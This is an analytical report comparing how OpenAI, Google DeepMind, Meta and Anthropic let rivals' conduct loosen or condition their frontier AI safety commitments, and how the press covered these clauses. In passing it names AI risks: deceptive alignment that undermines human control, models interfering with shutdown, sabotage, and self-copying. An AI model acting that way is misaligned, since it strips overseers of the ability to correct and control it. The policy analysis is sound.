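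Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the decision looked like a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, argued that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to particular people, such as children or those living in authoritarian states. But an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable to handle the problem through terms of service. He said persuasion was hard to test before release and harder to define than help with a biological or cyber attack.

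Mowshowitz thought this missed the extreme case. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI now tracks only harms that are immediate or irreversible, and he argued that the harm from such a model would in practice be irreversible, because the people it persuaded would not want to undo it.

That week the press also reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report on safety testing that usually accompanies a new model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The new framework requires testing for every frontier model intended for outside users and for lesser updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, and the internal Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. Whether OpenAI must test a model can therefore depend on whether it classes the model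 as frontier. Bogen told Fortune that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. For the same reason, The Decoder overstated OpenAI's commitment when it said the company planned to publish its reports with each new model launch.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a narrower point about fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model extra training on a particular kind of task. Both Fortune and Euronews Next reported it. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for specific kinds of misuse, because an attacker who trained a model on virology problems, for example, might get more dangerous help from it than from the ordinary version. OpenAI dropped that general promise from the 2025 framework, which mentions fine-tuning during tests as an example of what the company should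 do when it plans to release a model's weights, since outsiders could then fine-tune the model themselves.

Euronews Next wrongly reported that OpenAI would now test only models whose weights it planned to release, which would exempt nearly all of its products. OpenAI still promises to test every frontier model it releases to outside users, and has narrowed only its commitment to test fine-tuned versions. Euronews Next also used Adler's phrase about OpenAI "quietly reducing its safety commitments" as a subheading in an article about the clause, so a hasty reader could easily have concluded that Adler was attacking the clause. In both articles he was complaining about the dropped tests, and he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped them. He was not very concerned about the decision itself, writing that removing a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it. Stein-Perlman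 thought that OpenAI had not followed this one.

The Decoder also mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. It quoted Johannes Heidecke, whom it described as the company's chief of preparedness, as saying that automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance". Digital Watch cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI had run some safety checks on earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released. The week before, twelve former employees had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, warning that the company's planned corporate restructuring could encourage it to cut corners.

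Digital Watch combined the clause, the lawsuit and the shorter testing into one account of a company lowering its standards to release products faster. The three are different kinds of evidence. OpenAI had already shortened its tests, if the sources were right. The former employees warned of a possible effect of a corporate change. The clause allowed OpenAI to loosen safeguards in future, and nobody quoted that week claimed that it had done so.

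### After April

The latest dated news report found on the clause is the Euronews Next article of 18 April. Detailed discussion followed on blogs and in research papers. Unlike the news reports, Mowshowitz's long commentary of 2 May reproduced section 4.3 in full, including the conditions. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, calls the section's language convoluted and points out that OpenAI itself would assess whether an adjustment raised the overall risk, which the news reports had not mentioned.

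Two research papers also discussed the clause that autumn. Coggins and colleagues' September finding about the chief executive's freedom to release dangerous models resembled Fortune's "critical risk" sentence and omitted the same conditions.

In October, Williams and colleagues compared the clause with those of five other companies. They mentioned a June warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". They also made a point absent from the April reports, that a company could face legal trouble if it loosens its safeguards because of a rival, since adopting them in the first place would have shown that it could foresee the harm.

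Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spent his career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill without its contribution, yet courts in some countries would hold all of them liable. The same reasoning might work against an AI company that blamed a rival's careless model. Williams and colleagues did not attempt a full legal analysis, so this risk is possible but not settled.

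They also thought that if companies loosened their safeguards gradually, a public backlash would come more slowly, though journalists might still notice the trend, particularly after a visible incident. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The searches did not specifically target later news articles about the clause, so some may exist.

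## Conditions tied to other developers at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind put a broader condition about other developers on the first page of its safety policy ten weeks before OpenAI published its clause. A search for the condition's wording found no news report that quoted it. Meta published its policy in the same month as Google DeepMind and defined its highest threshold partly in terms of other companies' models.

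### Google DeepMind's first version

Google DeepMind first published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, four days before Google signed the Seoul commitments. The framework set seven capability thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels, in four areas: AI systems that act on their own, biological attacks, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

This version had no condition about other developers. If a model neared a threshold before the right safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind "would put on hold" further work or release, or take extra steps such as designing more precise tests. Other companies served only as a standard for one tier of safeguards, which consisted of the full range of protections then usual in the industry.

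Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* listed the four areas, and its reporter found the company's progress towards more scientific methods encouraging. Specialists were more critical. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the company for using the word "aim" often and "commit" never, and for not tying particular safeguards to test results.

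That complaint may help explain when Google DeepMind added its condition about other developers. A company has little need for a reason to withhold a safeguard if it hasn't promised a particular one. Google DeepMind added the condition in the second version of its framework, which also recommended a security level for each misuse threshold.

### The condition of February 2025

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 4 February 2025. In the introduction, the company described the safety of frontier AI as a global public good. It argued that certain safeguards lose much of their "social value" unless developers apply them broadly, and recommended them to the whole industry. It also said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether other relevant organisations adopted similar ones.

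The argument leading up to the condition concerns certain safeguards, which Google DeepMind did not list, but the condition covers all "the protocols described in this Framework". Those include testing models for dangerous abilities, which is just as useful when a rival skips it. Google DeepMind probably had only those safeguards in mind, but it did not limit the condition to them. It had also already begun to apply the framework. Its *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post announcing the new version, mentions using the framework to evaluate Gemini 2.0.

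The argument is strongest for security against theft, because a careful company's expensive precautions protect the public much less if thieves can steal an equally capable model from a careless one. Google DeepMind graded its security recommendations on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. Higher levels on the scale guard against stronger attackers. Google DeepMind recommended level 4, the highest it recommended for any model, for one that could automate all of AI research at a competitive cost. It accepted that this might slow innovation substantially, and insisted that the whole field had to adopt that level of security.

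The argument is weaker for what Google DeepMind called deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. It wrote that effective protection requires safeguards on every AI system with critical capabilities. That may be true of the danger as a whole, but Google's monitoring would still catch a misbehaving Google model, whatever other companies did.

OpenAI can use its clause only after a rival has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind could have cited its condition as soon as it reached a threshold, even if it was the first to do so, provided other companies had not adopted similar protocols. The company did not say which organisations were relevant or how many of them had to act.

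Google DeepMind also set no minimum for its own protections. OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, but Google DeepMind's introduction contains neither limit. Because the introduction uses the word "may", the company could still adopt everything regardless of what other developers do, but an outsider could never show that it had broken the condition.

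The February version does not require Google DeepMind to tell the public that it is relying on the condition. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies, states that the company aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a threshold and posed "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Officials could then learn of a decision to hold back safeguards, but only if the company judged the remaining risk to be that serious.

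Several internal councils at Google DeepMind, including one on the safety of artificial general intelligence, were to approve the company's response when a model neared a threshold. The company did not say whether these councils would also decide whether other developers had done too little. It had also softened its promise to stop. In 2024 it had said it would either put work on hold or add protocols, but it later said only that a response "may involve" putting work on hold.

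### September 2025: the condition goes and comparisons arrive

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, dropped the statement that adoption might depend on others. The introduction also no longer describes the safeguards as recommendations for the industry, although a later section still recommends minimum security levels for the whole field. The company kept the passage on social value, writing that its own adoption would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". That claim concerns how much good the safeguards do and does not put Google DeepMind's own adoption in doubt.

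The condition no longer appears in the introduction, but the same revision made rivals' models a factor in Google DeepMind's decisions about individual releases. A new summary sets out when the risk from a model that has reached a misuse threshold is acceptable. One consideration is "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models". Google DeepMind explains that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the risk added by its own release is "likely low".

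From September 2025, a rival's release matters. It is weighed much like the "baseline risk" that OpenAI's advisory group considers under section 4.2, and neither requires an announcement. In Google DeepMind's fuller example, the rival's safeguards are less effective than Google DeepMind's, but the example does not set a minimum requirement.

The company did not extend this reasoning to models that could speed up or automate AI research. The list of considerations for releasing them leaves out what other companies' models can do. This is consistent with the logic of marginal risk, because a rival's carelessness does not make a company less likely to lose control of its own research system.

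For theft, however, comparisons with other companies apply to both kinds of model. Google DeepMind can apply the recommended security level or judge a lower level adequate, for example if its protections "match or exceed" those on other models with similar capabilities or risks. This resembles a floor, but a lower one than OpenAI's, because matching other models' protections is enough. The company does not say whether it must match the best-protected, the typical or the worst-protected of those models.

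It also changed the grounds for adjusting the recommended levels. In February, one ground was that a model was no more capable than other widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In September, the comparison became publicly available models with weaker security, which would limit the benefit of higher security. The February test used other companies' models as evidence that an ability might be less dangerous than feared, while the September test allows an adjustment even if the ability is just as dangerous, because another company has protected it poorly.

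That reason is sound if the rival has published its model's weights, since nobody then needs to steal them. It is less convincing if the rival only sells access and guards the weights poorly. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing the rival's model and a 2% chance of stealing Google's. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one model is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98), or about 12%. If Google lowered its security to match the rival's, the chance would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.90), or 19%. Extra security at Google adds little only if the thieves it stops would have stolen the rival's model anyway.

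### The version of April 2026

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April 2026. It was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, an article on the advertising trade site PPC Land.

Google DeepMind kept its wording on rivals almost unchanged and applied it to more models. It added a lower tier of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm. One of these levels covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and the company may weigh other companies' safeguards when it releases a model that has reached that level.

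Two other changes were stricter. In September, Google DeepMind had introduced its tests of acceptable risk with the words "if, for example", which made them only illustrations, and in April it dropped "for example". It also raised the security it recommends for its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds from level 2 to what it calls level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. But matching other companies' security can still be adequate, so Google DeepMind may not have to meet the higher level if all the others stay at level 2.

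| | May 2024 | February 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own adoption "may depend" on others | No | Yes | No | No |
| Some safeguards lose social value unless widely applied | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals' safeguards count in release decisions | No | No | Yes, for misuse | Yes, for misuse, including the new lower tier |
| Comparison that can justify lower security | None | Similar available models have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks | Similar available models have weaker security | Same as September 2025 |
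| Putting work on hold | "Would", or add protocols | "May" | No mention | No mention |

### What reporters covered instead

Coverage of version 2.0 led with deceptive models. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), published on the morning of the release, opened with techniques for handling systems that might one day trick people into giving up control. It also noted that an international AI summit in Paris was a week away.

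Press coverage of version 3.0 focused mainly on manipulation. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* also mentioned closer oversight of models that Google uses internally. SiliconANGLE (2025) described the new risk categories and the sharper line between routine problems and the gravest threats. Both quoted the company's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which covers manipulation and models that might interfere with attempts to direct, modify or shut them down, but does not mention other developers' safeguards.

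Version 3.1 was the only version launched without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in a specialist newsletter. The company added a short passage about the new tier to its September post. Rijo wrote about version 3.1 for advertisers five months later and led with the security levels.

The clearest discussion of the February condition came from researchers. The October 2025 study by Williams and colleagues covered six companies, including Google DeepMind, which had deleted the sentence a month earlier. The condition appears to have made no headlines, but a reporter could have described it in words the search missed.

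### Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold

Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds do not change when a rival releases a model. Since September 2025, the company has measured how much a model helps an attacker, compared with a world without generative AI. It considers other companies' models only later, when deciding how much protection is enough. Meta considers them earlier, when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need its strictest measures.

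Meta was late to adopt a safety policy. In May 2024, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, it had begun testing its Llama 3 model for some dangerous abilities but had made no commitments based on the results. It published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The framework describes scenarios that could end in catastrophe. Meta rates a model critical if the model would "uniquely enable" one of them and Meta cannot reduce the risk, and it promises to stop developing such a model. It rates a model high if the model would significantly help bring about a catastrophe without making one possible, and does not release it until safeguards have lowered the risk.

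Suppose Meta tests a model in March and finds that it could guide a small group through an attack that no other tool makes possible. Meta rates the model critical and stops work. In June another company releases a model that can do the same. Meta's model no longer fits the definition of critical because the attack no longer depends on it, even though Meta has not changed the model or loosened a safeguard. Meta's staff reach this result by applying the threshold as written, without invoking an exception.

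The model might then be rated high risk, and Meta would still not release it. The rating depends on how Meta measures "significant" help. If Meta compares its model with everything now available, including the rival's, an attacker gains little from Meta's model and the rating could fall again.

The phrase "uniquely enable" is also unclear about whether a rival's model counts because of what it can do or because of what an attacker can get out of it. On the second, stricter reading, a rival's model with working safeguards could never justify the release of an unprotected model, because an attacker would still need Meta's model. The difference is especially important for Meta because it has released many models as downloadable weights, and users can strip the refusals out of those.

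The definition puts the heaviest duty on whichever company is ahead. A developer that stays a few months behind the leaders might never have a critical model, however dangerous its models become, because another company will always have released the ability first. If two companies used the same definition and released equally dangerous models, neither model would be unique, and both companies could make the same excuse as the asbestos mine owners in Williams and colleagues' example.

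A practical argument for Meta's approach is that if a catastrophe is already possible with someone else's model, halting work on a second one sacrifices its benefits and prevents little. But this assumes that the first model will remain available and exploitable. If the rival withdrew its model or repaired its safeguards, Meta's would be the only route to the attack, and Meta could not take back any weights it had already published.

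News reports on the policy concentrated on the pledge to stop developing models that Meta judged too risky. No search was run for articles that mentioned the word "uniquely", so it is unclear whether any outlet explained what the pledge depended on. METR still listed the Frontier AI Framework in a survey that included the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety policy, but Meta may have replaced the framework since, and no search was run for a newer one.

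| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | Meta, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What other developers do | Build or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Offer similar models with weak safeguards or security | Release a model that makes the same catastrophe possible |
| What can change | Safeguards in one area of risk | Adoption of any protocol in the framework | The protection that counts as enough | Whether the model is critical |
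| Minimum that remains | More protection than the rival, and no meaningful rise in overall risk | None stated | Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable | The rules for the lower rating |
| Notice to the public | Yes | None required | None required | None, since no safeguard formally changes |

### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Williams and colleagues are the main source on similar wording at other companies. They found mild comparisons with publicly available tools in Microsoft's and Amazon's policies. xAI, which METR lists among the companies with a policy, is not among the six companies where they found references to competitors' models. Their study is a year old, and any of these three companies may have changed its wording since.

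### Why OpenAI's clause made headlines

Part of the contrast may come from uneven searching, because several searches covered OpenAI's clause and only one covered Google DeepMind's condition. Still, several outlets put OpenAI's clause in their headlines, and nothing comparable turned up for Google DeepMind, so a real difference is likely. The explanations below are hypotheses, some better supported than others.

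The best-supported explanation is that reporters relied on the companies' own announcements. OpenAI gave its clause a bullet point in its blog post, and reporters based their accounts of the clause largely on that post. Google DeepMind's February post called security "a collective-action problem" and urged all developers to work together on it, but left out the sentence saying that the company's own adoption of its framework's protocols might depend on what other developers did. A reporter working from the post would have read an appeal for cooperation. The September coverage also followed the company's post closely.

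Wording probably played a part too. OpenAI described an event that is easy to picture, in which a rival releases a dangerous system and OpenAI responds. Google DeepMind named no event and put its condition at the end of a 55-word sentence about social value and recommendations to industry. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because no reporter has said why they passed over the sentence.

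Placement alone does not explain why OpenAI's clause drew more attention, since it is on page 12 and Google DeepMind's condition was on page 1. But people often skip introductions. AGORA recommended version 2.0 to its readers as especially important, yet its copy omits the introductory material, including the condition. That copy still includes a later remark that the recommended security levels are "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them.

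Other news may also have affected the coverage. OpenAI's clause appeared in a week of reports about shortened safety tests and a model released without a system card, and it fitted a story journalists were already writing. On the day Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework, Google also dropped from its AI Principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, which was a simpler story about a broken promise. There is no direct evidence that this drew reporters away from the framework.

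Meta's threshold was even harder to report as a competitor clause, because it is part of a definition. A reader who saw that Meta would stop work on a critical model would have to look up what "critical" meant, and then work out that another company's release could change whether a model qualified.

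## Anthropic's competitor clauses and the February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, before the other three companies. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in response to another developer's actions. Anthropic widened that right in October 2024 but did not list the change in its change log. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and made its promises to delay depend on competitors. Larger news outlets covered the rewrite than had covered OpenAI's clause.

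### The pledge of 2023

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which it based loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological material. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet likely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself without help. Anthropic promised to secure such a model against theft before training it, and to have experts try hard to misuse it before release.

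Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release if its ability to build more powerful models outran its ability to meet its safety policy's requirements. It expected the level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, the company called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of a policy it was adopting unilaterally.

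Anthropic also ruled out the kind of comparison that Meta later built into its threshold. A model could drop to a lower level if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But Anthropic would not count other companies' language models toward that change, because doing so could start a race to the bottom. A catastrophic risk from another company's model did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to pose one.

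The one exception was for an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's example in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 post on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it, and if AI would be useful in the defence. A competitor that merely had weaker safeguards would not have met this description.

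### The footnote of October 2024

A year later Anthropic replaced the emergency exception with a much broader one. It appears in footnote 18 of version 2.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 15 October 2024, and in the same words in footnote 17 of version 2.2, from May 2025.

The footnote applies when another frontier developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without safeguards equivalent to those Anthropic requires, and its actions "pose a serious risk for the world". Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so it might lower its required safeguards. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

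OpenAI adopted the same kind of clause six months later, but added conditions on relative protection and overall risk that Anthropic's clause lacked. Anthropic instead assumed that it would add little to the risk. Anthropic could also act before the rival had reached the threshold. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not promise to seek regulation.

Anthropic attached the footnote to its rule on policy changes. Under that rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up. Anthropic also had to publish the new text before it took effect. The natural reading seems to be that a decision to lower safeguards counted as a policy change, so the board would have had to approve it and the public would have known in advance.

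The footnote was an exception to strict rules. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not immediately put in place the level 3 safeguards a model needed, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

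Few readers would have known about the exception. The change log for version 2.0 lists eleven notable changes but not the broader footnote. It presents the update as more flexible while "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a similar, unqualified promise.

Searches turned up no news reports from before 2026 that mentioned the emergency exception or the footnote, although some may exist. Researchers did notice the footnote, which Williams and colleagues discussed in October 2025, a year after it appeared.

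### Two sets of safeguards

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed its general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards and replaced it with two lists, one of what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It hopes to promote the industry list through its own example, research and lobbying, but it "cannot commit" to following that list unilaterally.

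The lists cover four capability thresholds. The gap between them is small for the first threshold and very wide for the last.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its current level 3 ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
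| Helping expert teams make new chemical or biological weapons | Extend level 3 protections to more uses, and send policymakers ideas for early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security at RAND level 4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems that have wide access and that people rely on heavily | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in regular reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
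| Automating the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, alignment tests, and reports with outside review | Strong arguments covering attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders, and the models' own goals |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for the first and third thresholds, though it gives no guarantee. For the fourth, it expects to lead the industry but says it cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. For that threshold, it mostly promises to do certain work, whereas the industry recommendation is a test of whether that work has succeeded. A company could complete its own plan and still be unable to argue that its model was safe.

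Two new kinds of document support the plan. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set public goals that are not "hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's released models and from some that it uses only internally.

In these reports, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If it judges that the risk across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

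The decision also needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust if the comparison "plays a major role". Williams and Freund describe this rule as applying whenever the decision is partly based on marginal risk, but Anthropic set a higher bar for approval than for disclosure. Anthropic does not say who judges whether a role is major. Even so, the rule goes further than those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which do not require board approval for ordinary release decisions.

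### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic's remaining promises about delay are in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", which lists three scenarios and what Anthropic will do in each. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies when Anthropic has built such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, roughly in line with its recommendations for the industry. It will delay development and release as needed until it has that argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

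The length of the lead therefore limits the delay. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and needs fourteen months to make its model safe. A competitor catches up after about nine months, and the duty to wait under this scenario ends about five months before the work is done. The duty may end earlier, because a lead can stop being significant before it disappears.

The opposite scenario, "Competitors have strong safety measures", applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is developing a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and delay its own work until it does.

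The scenario applies only if all competitors are careful. If three are careful and one is careless, Anthropic has no duty under it to match the three. The requirement of strong evidence makes the scenario harder still to meet. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each of four competitors was careful, and the judgements were independent, it would be only about 66% sure that all four were (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

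The third scenario, "General upleveling", applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt something as good at the same cost or less. It is not limited to highly capable models. Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay. If a rival developed a much better filter for questions about biological weapons, Anthropic would have to try to match it, but could keep selling its models while it worked.

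### How the default reversed

The old policy required Anthropic to have the safeguards but allowed it to lower them if a rival was careless. The new policy starts from Anthropic's own, more modest plans and requires it to delay only if it is ahead or its competitors are careful. Williams and Freund make the same point about safeguards generally, which used to start high and could be lowered, but now start lower and may be raised.

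This changes what happens when nobody knows much about competitors, which is most of the time. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Before 2026, Anthropic still had a duty when it lacked that information, but since then it has tended not to have one.

| What Anthropic can establish about highly capable models | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
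|---|---|---|
| No competitor is close to having one | Required safeguards or no further training or release | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| All competitors that have one are careful | Required safeguards or no further training or release | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
| One competitor is careless | Required safeguards, unless Anthropic decides to lower them | No stated duty to delay |
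| Not enough evidence to tell | Required safeguards | Best judgement, with no clear duty to delay |

The difference in the third row is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic could have used the footnote to reach much the same result. But it would have had to lower a published standard, probably with the board's approval, acknowledge the risk and lobby the government. Now it has no standard to lower in that situation. Some of the old duties survive in the rules for Risk Reports, which require Anthropic to make similar admissions and describe its lobbying if it relies on marginal risk.

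The reversal also affects less capable models. Neither of the first two scenarios covers a model that helps people make biological weapons but cannot dramatically speed up research. Anthropic promises to keep its level 3 protections for such a model, but Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep that promise.

### Changes between April and July 2026

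On 2 April 2026, Anthropic published version 3.1 of the policy. In its list of updates, Anthropic said that readers had found two passages unclear, and that it had always been free to pause in circumstances the policy did not mention. In the Appendix A passage, Anthropic now states that the scenarios do not prevent it from "refraining from training or deploying models" at other times, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

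This is a fair correction to anyone who thought the February text forbade other pauses. But a company is always free to pause, and "strongly consider" commits Anthropic only to thinking about it. Outsiders could have seen Anthropic break its 2023 pledge, but they could not show that it had failed to consider a pause strongly enough.

Later edits to the definition of "highly capable" may matter more, because the first two scenarios depend on it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest version found, took effect on 8 July. Under its definition, a model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research.

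Dramatic acceleration means roughly double the fastest extended rate of progress seen before AI contributed much to research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The trend must also look likely to lead to even faster progress.

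The July edit explicitly excluded a case in which progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools doubled it back to normal. AI would then be responsible for half of the year's progress, but the overall speed would be unchanged, so the model would not qualify under the second test. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at a steady pace instead of taking off. It admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

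Anthropic also strengthened outside scrutiny. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising to show complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees now receive the full version, and the others receive a lightly redacted one.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

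In the policy, Anthropic mainly makes the familiar argument that a careful developer who pauses alone loses ground and influence to careless ones. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement the same day, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite, only some of which concern competitors. The first was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such trials ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had used the stricter safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

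The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead.

The third was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the requirements for more dangerous models by itself. It cited a RAND report that described the report's highest level of security, against the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". This argument is about feasibility as much as competition, because if no company can reach that level today, Anthropic could not have met the requirement even if every competitor had promised to try.

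Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. It also said the old policy had successes, including pushing it to build better filters against weapons questions and encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. As a further reason, Williams and Freund say that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force an expensive upgrade or a pause.

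On 10 February, two weeks before rewriting its safety policy, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in detail that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with one that, according to Williams and Freund, corresponds to the higher of the two old research thresholds. The rewrite removed a duty that was coming close to applying, though the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it.

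In arguing for the rewrite, Anthropic incorrectly said that its previous policy had committed it to acceptable levels of absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Footnote 17 of that policy allowed it to lower its safeguards when others did not do the same.

### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described the old exception more accurately. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published on the day of the release, he wrote in a personal capacity that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He expected some people to be upset, because the policy had easily given the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

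His "always" is a slight overstatement. The kind of warning he described first appeared in the policy in October 2024. The 2023 emergency exception covered a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic said in the same document that other companies' dangerous models did not excuse its own.

Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and he wanted people to treat them as works in progress instead of "sacred cows". Williams and Freund report that he also stressed how much effort the level 3 protections had taken. He said the biggest change in the new version was the retreat from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

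The dispute centres on the word "implied". Williams and Freund report that some critics argue the commitment was stronger than Anthropic's side now suggests. The older texts support these critics. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it committed to pause, and in 2025 that it "will pause training" in a defined situation. Both are explicit promises, though each policy had an exception. Other people complained that Anthropic had let the public think the promise was binding, and that they now had less reason to trust its new promises. Anthropic's submission to the British government and its 2024 change log make that complaint hard to dismiss.

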